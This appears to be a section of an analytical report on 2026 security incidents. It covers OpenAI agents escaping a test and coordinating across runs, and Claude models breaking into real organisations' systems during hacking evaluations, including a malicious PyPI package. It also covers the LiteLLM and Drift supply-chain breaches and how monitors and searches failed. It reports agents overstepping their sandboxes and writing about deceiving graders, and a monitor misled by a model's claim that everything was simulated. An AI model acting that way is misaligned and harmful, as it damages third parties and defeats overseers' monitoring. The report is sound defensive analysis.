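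OpenAI states that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about trying to deceive the test's graders, and the tampering OpenAI observed did not affect the logs its monitors read. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what had happened, and it acknowledges that hindsight improved its later searches for such behaviour. It also gives no false-alarm rate. It is easier to find a known incident in old transcripts, as OpenAI did when it reviewed millions of past runs and Anthropic did when it reviewed its own evaluations, than to spot a new one as it happens.

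### OpenAI's explanation and its new rules

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it gives several reasons why they didn't. Agents can behave in new ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and recognising this behaviour may require experts from several teams. Monitoring was uneven across the research environment. The leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The company also stresses that the agents used previously unknown flaws and coordinated with each other in ways it had not expected.

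*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026), a security engineer's critique, puts more weight on ordinary mistakes. OpenAI isolated its agents from each other but let all of them reach a shared service that had network access, which Horatau calls a classic failure of isolation. Engineers who build sandboxes for web browsers have long assumed that an intruder will eventually get out, so they add monitoring and further barriers. The critique is persuasive about design, and OpenAI's own plan now calls for overlapping, independent controls. On detection, the novelty argument has some merit, because before May few responders would have had reason to look for messages between supposedly separate test runs. It is less convincing for 27 June, because responders had found such messages by then.

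OpenAI's plan addresses both missing alerts and poor escalation. To get more alerts, OpenAI is adding sensors on individual machines, a common monitoring standard across research systems, and deception-based tripwires that work on the same principle as canary tokens. To improve escalation, it is writing down who has the authority to stop a run and which behaviours require a response, including unauthorised coordination between agents in different runs. Under such a rule, the message board alone should have been enough to escalate the case on 27 June, whatever the responders thought of the port sweep.

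Under the plan, OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its chain-of-thought monitors flag concerning activity. If the staff who are paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If these deadlines had applied to the alert of 19 July, the runs would have stopped by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the earliest time OpenAI gives for the theft of the 956 secrets.

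This rule reverses the responders' choice on 27 June, when they let the run continue because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. False alarms will now interrupt legitimate research, and there could be many of them in evaluations that consist of hacking. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. A team with limited time could therefore check long runs on unsolved tasks first.

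## Anthropic's search of 141,006 evaluation runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test. This led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own past tests using stored transcripts, which record the model's reasoning, its actions and the responses it received. It found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, in runs going back to April, and that nobody at Anthropic had noticed at the time.

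According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on Thursday 23 July. That day, staff found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and they stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day they had identified all three incidents, which took place in six runs, four of them against the same organisation. On Monday 27 July Anthropic notified the three organisations and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment the runs had used. It published its account on 30 July.

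The search took about a day, but the earliest incidents had gone undetected for 85 to 114 days, depending on when in April they happened.

### Choosing and reading the transcripts

Anthropic selected 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, then looked for evidence that the model had got online from an environment that should have been sealed. Because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, it used an "agentic search", in which AI agents look through them. Anthropic does not describe the agents' instructions or say how many transcripts they passed to people.

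Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so the base-rate problem applies here too. If the agents had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless transcripts, staff would have received 141 false alarms along with the six real cases. Staff could read that many for a one-off search, even though each known breach involved at least ten hours of work by the model. Stored records also let investigators search again when they think of a better question, but by then the damage has already happened.

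Knowing what to look for was harder, because all six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. As in OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, attacks are expected, and an attack is a breach when its target is real. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that existing monitoring tools flag most of the hacking a model is supposed to do. It adds that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

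Some transcripts contained plain warnings. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website but continued. An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 was harder to catch because it kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation.

### Why nobody was looking

Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment Irregular had built did have internet access. Anthropic calls this both a "misunderstanding" between the two firms and a "misconfiguration". These are different faults, because a misunderstanding means the firms unknowingly disagreed about how the test should be set up, whereas a misconfiguration means somebody set it up wrongly.

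Irregular's statements mostly support the second explanation. It says internet access was "unintentionally made available". In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the isolation controls had not been configured and that Irregular fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. But Irregular also says that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and it plans to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers. So the two firms may also have understood this test differently.

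Anthropic says that either firm could have found the error by reviewing the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped. It is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

The belief that the environment was sealed made all this checking seem unnecessary. An attack in a sealed environment can only hit fictional targets, so a strange transcript matters for the model's score but hardly at all for security. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. In a company-wide security effort that began in April, it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews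 on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If Anthropic had reviewed one transcript in ten, it would have had a 53% chance of missing all six runs, even if its reviewer recognised every breach it read. Anthropic does not say what share of transcripts it sampled.

A simpler check would have been to flag any traffic to public addresses from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. There should be no such traffic, so the rule would cause few false alarms, and it would not depend on whether the hacking was legitimate. But people would write this rule only if they suspected that the environment might not be sealed.

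Some security specialists blame Irregular for more than a wrong setting. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec, quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, said that monitoring these tests seemed like a problem to solve before selling them. The Record also sees a possible contradiction in Irregular's plan to expand manual review, which the company had called insufficient. That criticism is weaker, because Irregular also calls manual review necessary. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that an outsider could not check anything in Irregular's account, which gives no dates or total number of incidents.

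### What the victims and the package registry noticed

One of the three affected organisations was a security company. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three, neither of which had detected the intrusion, and was still trying to reach the third. Later in the same account, Anthropic writes that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity", without limiting this to two, though it could not have known this about an organisation it had yet to reach. By 9 September it had notified everyone affected, but it did not say whether the third organisation had noticed anything.

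Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, and PyPI's own security systems removed it in less than an hour. Fifteen outside systems had installed it by then. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors, which routinely install new packages in isolation to inspect them.

PyPI (2026) describes one of its automated defences, in which reports from trusted reporters carry extra weight and can trigger a quarantine. Anthropic does not say whether this feature removed Claude's package.

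PyPI had no information about the test and could not see Claude's reasoning, but its task was easier because a package that steals credentials is suspicious whoever publishes it. Anthropic had a full transcript of how Claude made and published the package, but did not recognise the breach until its July search. The automatic removal dealt with only part of the breach, because Claude had already collected one company's credentials, which it used to enter that company's database. Nothing suggests that the removal led anyone to trace the package to Anthropic.

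### The fourth incident

On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed another breach. It happened in January 2026, three months before the earliest of the others, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in a test environment from the same firm. Anthropic found it in August, six to eight months later.

Anthropic found the breach partly by luck. It was assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when it came across a set that the July search had missed. The runs in that set had also had internet access, and Anthropic found the breach when it scanned them.

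Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, says the search of 141,000 transcripts initially missed the case, which could mean that the agents read the transcript and failed to recognise the breach. Anthropic's wording suggests instead that the transcript was never among those searched. If so, the July search had the same weakness as the original monitoring, because it covered the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could reach the internet, and Anthropic was still wrong about which runs those were.

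The January run also produced a signal unrelated to the internet, a failed abort command. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and in the meantime it broke into a third party's machine. An alert for failed abort commands might have led someone to check the run early, without anyone having to interpret the model's reasoning.

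### Recall

Recall is the share of real incidents that a search finds:

recall = incidents found ÷ (incidents found + incidents missed).

The July search found three of the four incidents now known, a recall of 75%, and six of the seven runs involved, or 86%. Both figures are upper limits, because any incident still undiscovered would lower them. Reading the flagged transcripts shows how many alarms were false, but not what the search missed.

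Finding three incidents therefore does not by itself show that there were only three. Suppose a search has a 90% chance of finding each incident, independently of the others. If there are three incidents, it will find all three 73% of the time. If there are instead six incidents and the search has only a 50% chance of finding each, it will find exactly three 31% of the time. Finding three would be unsurprising in both cases, so investigators need separate evidence of how likely the search is to find each incident.

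Reading a random sample of the rejected transcripts would provide little evidence when incidents are this rare. If staff read 3,000 of them and found no breach, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one in 1,000. Across 141,006 runs, that rate would still allow up to about 141 breaches.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones.

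This is better evidence than the July result for two reasons. The first stage looked for traces of internet access in the transcripts, so it depended less on beliefs about which environments were sealed. The four known incidents also served as a test of the search, though a small one, since a search with only 50% recall would find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic already knew about these incidents when it designed the search. Hiding a varied set of artificial breaches among the transcripts would test recall more thoroughly.

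When Claude reviews Claude's transcripts, it may also accept the original model's mistaken reasoning. Anthropic found this problem in a separate monitor that reads transcripts after a run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The wider search found the Mythos 5 incident despite this reasoning.

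A search of Anthropic's records cannot find incidents that involved only other developers' models. Meta and OpenAI have also reported that their models attacked outside companies during Irregular's tests. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected. Opus 4.7 found signs of earlier visitors in the company it attacked, including a user called "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects that other AI instances left these signs. If another developer's model created that account, the transcript is in that developer's records.

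Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This gives METR a chance to look for missed cases. METR could not do so for its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), because it worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the August risk report.

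### Changes to monitoring

Anthropic now runs a live classifier on its internal cybersecurity evaluations. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents.

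Anthropic replayed the first three incidents to see which monitors would have caught them. It reports that the new live classifier catches them reliably, but it built the classifier after learning of those incidents and gives no detection or false-alarm rates. It gives more detail for three older monitors.

| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against misuse for hacking | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
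| Classifier that blocks risky agent actions | 55% of actions blocked | 66% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Review of transcripts after the run | About 50% of attack actions flagged | About 1% of actions flagged | Flagged, but probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

The hacking filters would be almost useless in a hacking test, even though they look best in this comparison. They reacted to the test instructions before the model had done anything, so they would also stop legitimate runs. Anthropic leaves these filters and the action classifier out of cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much.

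New rules for outside testers address this by giving the monitor more context. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to state which targets, actions and networks are allowed. A monitor that knows those limits follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. A violation ends the exercise and alerts a person. Because the monitor checks whether an attack is permitted, it can allow one on the intended target and still catch the same attack on a third party.

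Testers should also give the model no internet access by default and verify the isolation before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. Under another rule, testers should confirm that each challenge can be solved, because models tend to look elsewhere when the target is offline, as Opus 4.6 did in January.

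## LiteLLM, 2026: a poisoned software package found by accident

In March 2026 a criminal group added credential-stealing code to LiteLLM, a Python package for AI developers. Most malicious packages on PyPI are new, like the one Claude Mythos 5 published during its test, so attackers have to persuade people to install them. LiteLLM already had a very large number of users, and many of their machines fetched the latest version automatically.

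### What LiteLLM does

LiteLLM is a gateway to language models. An application sends it requests in a single format, and LiteLLM passes each one to OpenAI, Anthropic or one of dozens of other providers, balances the load between them and logs the calls. If the parcel company's agents used models from several providers, its engineers could connect the agents to LiteLLM instead of writing separate code for each provider.

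The gateway needs the company's key for every provider, so an intruder who reaches it can take all the keys at once. The same machine often holds credentials for cloud services and databases. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* notes that this makes gateways valuable to thieves, although the March attackers were not specifically targeting AI systems. Many people also run LiteLLM without choosing it, because agent frameworks and plug-ins install it as a dependency, a package that another package needs. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), people and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week.

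### From a security scanner to two malicious releases

The attack began at Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, a free scanner that thousands of software projects run automatically to look for weaknesses. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's build system and stole an access token. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began to replace its credentials. Trend Micro quotes Aqua's later admission that the replacement "wasn't atomic", meaning that Aqua did not cancel all the old credentials at once. The attackers may therefore have used an old credential that still worked to read some of the new ones.

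On 19 March a group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to tamper with Trivy. It published a poisoned release of the scanner, version 0.69.4 (BoostSecurity, 2026), and redirected all but one of the version tags on Trivy's plug-in for GitHub's automation service. A tag is a label for one version of the code, and anyone with enough rights over a repository can move it to different code. Projects that used the redirected tags then received code that searched the build machine's memory and files for secrets.

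LiteLLM ran a Trivy scan whenever it built its software. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three weaknesses that contributed to the breach. The scan ran in the same environment as all the other build steps. That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing new LiteLLM releases. And LiteLLM had not specified which version of Trivy to use, so it could receive a new release of Trivy without anyone deciding to upgrade.

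Three days after the attack, their "present understanding" was that the compromised scanner had read the publishing credentials. PyPI gives the same explanation. Trend Micro traces the theft to the GitHub plug-in, but LiteLLM's builds ran on a different service, CircleCI, so the poisoned Trivy release is the more likely route.

The attackers got in through Trivy, which LiteLLM had installed to find security problems. A scanner has to read almost everything in the environment it inspects, so a compromised one can collect secrets without reading anything unusual. Scanning every build gave the attackers more opportunities to steal secrets than not scanning at all. Checking the scan results would not have revealed the theft, because the poisoned plug-in went on to run the genuine scan and produced normal output. The plug-in sent the stolen data to an address that misspelt Aqua Security's name.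 A rule that let build machines contact only approved addresses would have blocked that.

On 24 March the attackers used LiteLLM's publishing credential to upload two releases to PyPI, bypassing the company's build process. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC, with malicious code in a file that runs when the gateway starts. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added a file ending in ".pth". Python runs such files every time it starts, even for programs that don't use LiteLLM. The code gathered passwords, cloud credentials, model providers' keys and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address that LiteLLM did not own. It also tried to install a hidden program that would contact the attackers every 50 minutes for more software to run.

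### The discovery, minute by minute

Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, found the malware because his laptop froze. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) includes the transcript of his investigation with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:52 | Attackers upload version 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | McMahon's code editor starts an old plug-in, which downloads the new version |
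| 11:07 | The malware starts to install its hidden program |
| 11:09 | McMahon forces the laptop to shut down, with about 11,000 processes running |
| 11:13 | He begins to investigate with Claude Code |
| 11:40 | They find the malicious file |
| 11:58 | He confirms that PyPI still offers the file and emails PyPI's security team |
| 12:00 | He emails LiteLLM |
| 12:02 | FutureSearch publishes a warning |
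| 12:04 | He shares the warning on Reddit |

The laptop froze because of a bug in the malware. The .pth file began by starting a second Python process. That process also ran the .pth file, which started a third, and so on until the machine could do nothing else, a failure known as a fork bomb. The bug also limited the damage, because the freeze led McMahon to force a shutdown, which interrupted the installation of the hidden program and left only an empty file.

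Claude Code at first treated the frozen laptop as an ordinary fault. It told McMahon that the strange commands he had seen were not malware and blamed a runaway loop in its own tools, which encode commands in a similar way. Later it blamed an update to the code editor. This was reasonable given the base rate, since very few crashes come from malware that nobody has reported before. McMahon doubted the explanation and kept asking. A search of his installed tools then matched the text he had seen on screen to a file inside the LiteLLM package. Claude Code also found that LiteLLM's public source repository had no release with that version number.

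McMahon writes that he would never have found the file on his own. The investigation took 27 minutes, but Claude Code warned him that the malware had probably sent his credentials out before the crash.

The attackers also tried to disrupt the response. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) reports that from 12:44 they flooded the public GitHub discussion of the attack with automated comments and used compromised maintainer accounts to close the discussion as "not planned".

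### What would have happened without the bug

Trend Micro thinks that without the fork bomb, the malware could have run undetected for days or weeks. Other malicious releases provide some evidence for and against this inference.

The crash caused by version 1.82.8 probably led people to both poisoned releases. The other, version 1.82.7, had similar code for stealing data but no .pth file, so it did not set off the fork bomb. It went online first, yet it does not appear in the timed updates in FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) until 12:30, after the warning about 1.82.8 had spread.

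Two later attacks suggest a shorter delay. On 27 March the same group poisoned telnyx, a package for telephone services, and PyPI received the first report after an hour and 45 minutes. In October a researcher reported another malicious LiteLLM release within half an hour. No crash appears in the accounts of either discovery. But by then security companies had more reason to watch for this kind of attack than they had on the morning of 24 March. A delay of several hours to a few days therefore seems more likely than weeks. Even one extra day would have mattered, because people and machines were downloading the two releases at a rate of more than a million a day.

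### How long the releases were available

The first-hand accounts differ on how long the releases stayed online. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39. Daniel Hnyk of FutureSearch used PyPI's public download data to count 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes (Willison, *LiteLLM Hack*, 2026). PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes, and more than 119,000 downloads.

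PyPI's figure is the most reliable. The two shorter periods would have ended at about 11:19 and 11:25, but McMahon could still download a fresh copy at 11:58. PyPI also dates the first report it received to 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which matches McMahon's email at 11:58. By PyPI's timing, it quarantined the releases, which stops further downloads, at about 13:11. An alert from NHS Digital (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38, but PyPI carried it out, so its time should be more accurate. It is unclear where the shorter figures came from.

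LiteLLM also tells anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems. It had worked with PyPI to delete the releases by 16:00, so this longer window is a cautious limit for searching records.

Before the attack, LiteLLM was installed about 1,700 times a minute on average. The malicious releases were downloaded about 780 times a minute on average, and PyPI estimates from this that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest.

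### Counting the organisations affected

A download count does not identify victims. One automated build system can download a package hundreds of times, and some downloads come from security companies. The LiteLLM team also could not contact everyone affected, because many had installed LiteLLM through another package.

LiteLLM instead published scripts, written by outside programmers, that search an organisation's build logs for the two version numbers. A scoping search like this can easily miss cases. By default, the scripts examine only jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44, so a user who corrected only the date would miss jobs from the last 27 minutes before the quarantine. The scripts also treat a job whose log no longer exists as having no match, so an organisation with missing logs could get a falsely reassuring result.

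Finding the package also doesn't reveal what the attackers took. The malware encrypted the stolen data so that only the attackers could read it. Even a victim who had recorded the outgoing traffic could not tell which credentials it contained. Datadog Security Labs therefore advises defenders to assume that every credential on an affected machine has leaked, and to look for hidden programs and unusual traffic as well as the package.

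Broader estimates came only in August. SOCRadar (2026) estimates more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 files from automated build systems. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) has the same numbers but describes the 434,000 as software pipelines.

"Files" is the more plausible reading. About 170 files per organisation is believable because one pipeline can produce many files. If each were a separate pipeline that had installed LiteLLM, there would be more than three pipelines for every recorded download. Security Arsenal (2026) attributes a third count, of 2,038 code repositories, to the security company Resecurity. Repositories are a different unit again, because one organisation can own many of them.

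SOCRadar calls its totals "reconstructed exposure". An organisation was exposed if the malware could have run on its machines. Proving theft would require evidence that a particular credential reached the attackers, and proving misuse would require a record of somebody using it. The totals therefore don't establish that 2,500 organisations lost working credentials. When Trend Micro wrote its analysis, no one had publicly confirmed that the attackers had used any stolen credentials.

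McMahon recognised the breach about an hour after the first malicious upload, but the OECD's summary dates from 11 August, 140 days after the attack. LiteLLM's own detection delay was also longer than an hour if measured from the theft of its publishing credential. According to the company, attackers stole the credential between 19 and 24 March, and nobody noticed until they used it.

### October: a key that nobody cancelled

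Attackers compromised LiteLLM again seven months later. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces this second breach to a mistake in May. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), LiteLLM accidentally published a file on 27 May containing the master key to a tool it used for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file from view and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

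On 10 October, 136 days later, an unidentified attacker used it. The tool held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose changes to code. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's rights, far more than the agents needed. The attacker used the token to run jobs that stole tokens from two engineers, then deleted the records of those jobs within minutes.

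On 21 October, between 10:08 and 11:08, the attacker overrode the protections on LiteLLM's code and pointed the release process at a lookalike repository owned by "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but that week the company had relaxed the rule to publish more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, and the attacker had tokens from two. Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at 11:39.

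Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported it at 12:06, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. Detection came 27 minutes after publication but more than ten days after the first use of the key. The attacker had left earlier signals, including jobs whose records soon disappeared and an override of the code's protections an hour and a half before publication. Both should be rare in ordinary work, so alerts on them would probably have caused few false alarms.

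In October there was evidence of misuse. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites a count of about 49,000 downloads by the cloud security company Wiz. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach. A defender who scoped the breach the next day would have been too late to prevent this testing.

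In both breaches, somebody already knew that a credential needed replacing, but Aqua did not fully replace its credentials and LiteLLM never cancelled its master key. A list of exposed credentials is therefore useful only if somebody tests that each old one has stopped working. The same applies to access tokens stolen from a service supplier.

### What each defence would have caught

After the March attack, PyPI and LiteLLM recommended several defences. Researchers have also tested automated inventories of AI systems. The table shows how four of these measures apply to the attack.

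| Defence | What it would have blocked or exposed | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version number | Automatic installation of the poisoned Trivy and LiteLLM releases | The redirected Trivy tags; deliberate upgrades that day |
| File or code hash | The code swapped in behind the Trivy tags | New malicious releases, which had valid hashes |
| Signed build record | LiteLLM releases uploaded from outside its build process | The scanner's theft of the credential |
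| AI bill of materials | Systems that had installed the bad releases | New malware that nobody had reported |

None of the four would have revealed that Aqua had replaced its credentials incompletely.

Pinning a dependency means installing one exact release instead of the newest. LiteLLM says its official container image, a ready-made copy of the gateway with everything it needs, was safe because it pins its dependencies. FutureSearch's main code was also safe because it allowed only much older versions of LiteLLM. The malware entered through the old plug-in, which didn't limit the version. Hnyk found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious versions.

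Pinning protects users only until they upgrade, so PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any release less than, say, three days old. PyPI quarantined all three malicious LiteLLM releases within three hours, so a three-day cooldown would have kept them out. But a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the user makes exceptions for them, and it works only if somebody else finds the malware first. In March, a user found the malware through a plug-in that had neither a pin nor a cooldown. If every user waited, discovery would depend on researchers who inspect new releases, as it did in October.

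A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the contents of a file. A project can keep a lock file that lists the expected hash of each package, and the installer rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. This helps when an attacker changes the code behind an existing label, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's tags. Pinning the plug-in to a tag would not have helped there. But a hash cannot show that a new release is safe. LiteLLM version 1.82.8 listed the correct hash of its own malicious file.

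A signed build record identifies the source code and build process that produced a file, and a digital signature protects the record from alteration. PyPI supports these records through Trusted Publishers, which also replaces long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived ones. Users who required a valid record could have rejected the March releases, because the attackers uploaded them from outside LiteLLM's build process. This would have worked only if LiteLLM had already been issuing records for its genuine releases, but it adopted Trusted Publishers after the attack.

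LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0 in October, so a signature could not distinguish it from a legitimate release. If the build record named the source repository, a program that compared the name exactly could have caught the extra hyphen, which a person might have overlooked. In November LiteLLM stopped signing releases with a stored key, which removes one thing an intruder could steal. This change would not have stopped the October attacker, who controlled the release process itself.

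An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the software, models and data in an AI system. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues built and tested a system that generates one automatically in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026). It extends CycloneDX, an existing format for software inventories, with entries such as the source of the training data, the model's runtime settings, and hashes of the model file and its container.

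Five small programs, which the researchers call agents, compile the inventory. The first lists installed packages before a job starts, and the second records what the job loads while it runs. The third records the model's structure and settings. The fourth looks up each package in public databases of known vulnerabilities, and the fifth computes hashes of the results and links them to the inventory, so that later changes can be detected.

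The researchers tested the system in a simulation of the secure environments where scientists analyse sensitive data. They ran a model that predicts cancer outcomes and compared keeping records by hand, with an ordinary software inventory, and with the automated AI inventory. They report 98.7% fidelity in reproducing the work, 96.2% precision in matching packages to known vulnerabilities, and 63% less manual oversight.

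These results are encouraging for record-keeping, but they do not measure breach detection. A precision of 96.2% means about one match in 26 was wrong, but the system's recall is unknown. The test also did not include a newly poisoned package. No database listed LiteLLM 1.82.8 as malicious at 10:58 on 24 March, so a lookup would have found nothing. The malware might also have interfered with the inventory. The agents are Python programs that run inside the job's container, and if they had used the same Python installation as the poisoned package, each of them would have started the malware too.

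The inventory would have been more useful later that day, once McMahon's warning was out. Without searching old build logs, the parcel company could have searched its inventories for the two version numbers and found every recorded system that used them, including those that had received LiteLLM through another package. But a laptop with a forgotten editor plug-in, like McMahon's, would probably not have been in an inventory of the company's AI systems.

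## Breaches that begin at a supplier: Drift, Cathedral and planted markers

A company that keeps every poisoned package off its machines can still lose data through a supplier that has permission to read it. In August 2025, thieves copied sales records from hundreds of companies through Drift, an AI chat product for company websites. Drift belongs to the software firm Salesloft, and its name is unrelated to drift in a model's data. Much like the parcel company's chat supplier, Drift talked to visitors and exchanged data with the customer's sales database, often one hosted by Salesforce.

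Drift held an OAuth token for each customer that had connected it to Salesforce. OAuth is a standard that lets one program act for a user in another without knowing the user's password. An administrator approves the connection once, and Salesforce then issues a token, a long string of characters that it accepts without requiring a password or a code from a phone again. Anyone who steals the string can therefore use the connection too.

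### The theft of Drift's tokens

Salesloft and Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, traced the intrusion to the GitHub account where Salesloft kept its code. The intruder downloaded code from the account and added a guest user, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. The dates below come from Salesloft, Google's threat intelligence group and Cloudflare, a network company that was among the victims.

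| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Intruder has access to Salesloft's GitHub account |
| 8 August | Thieves begin to copy customers' Salesforce data with the stolen tokens |
| 12 August | Thieves enter Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 17 August | Thieves copy Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens; Salesloft posts a notice |
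| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft tell Cloudflare that it is affected |
| 26 August | Google publishes a warning with technical details |
| 28 August | Google extends the warning to every service connected to Drift |

Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft detected the breach around five months after the first access in March and 12 days after the first use of the tokens. Cloudflare took 11 days to detect it, and did so only because its suppliers got in touch.

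The first estimate of the damage was also too narrow. Salesloft's early notices concerned the connection to Salesforce, but Google found that the thieves had also taken tokens for other services. They had used some of these on 9 August to read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. A customer that had checked only its Salesforce logs after the first notice would have had to investigate again eight days later.

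### Why a valid token hides a theft

When the thieves presented a stolen token, Salesforce accepted it and logged the session under the Drift connection. Signature detection had no malicious file to match, and permission rules didn't help much because Drift was allowed to read the records that the thieves copied. Customers could still check whether the connection was behaving as Drift normally did.

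The source address was probably the best signal. Google reported that the thieves worked through rented cloud servers and Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Okta, which sells login software, had configured its Salesforce account to accept the Drift connection only from approved addresses, so an attempt to use a stolen token against it failed. Other customers could have set the same restriction, although it locks out a supplier that moves to new servers without warning.

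Volume was a weaker signal because it came late. The attacker exported Cloudflare's support cases in one bulk job that lasted about three minutes. If telemetry had been delayed as long as Microsoft's audit records are, an alert on that job would have reached a defender long after the data was gone. The alert could still have led to the breach being detected days earlier.

The type of query the thieves ran could have given earlier warning. Before copying anything, they counted the records in several tables and looked at how the database was organised, which a chat product rarely needs to do. Their requests also included the names of general-purpose Python tools. They later deleted some of their query jobs, but Google found that this did not remove the logs, so customers could still investigate.

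The thieves searched the copied data for passwords and cloud keys, which people often paste into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all. The thieves could have used each one to enter another system, again using a valid token.

### Cathedral's agents and Anthropic's business software

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral tested whether AI agents could get into the AI developer Anthropic through its suppliers' software. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. Cathedral reported that its agents found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic’s Business Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents got in through ordinary third-party tools for administration, sales, HR and IT.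 Cathedral's draft report lists pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models among the material the agents reached.

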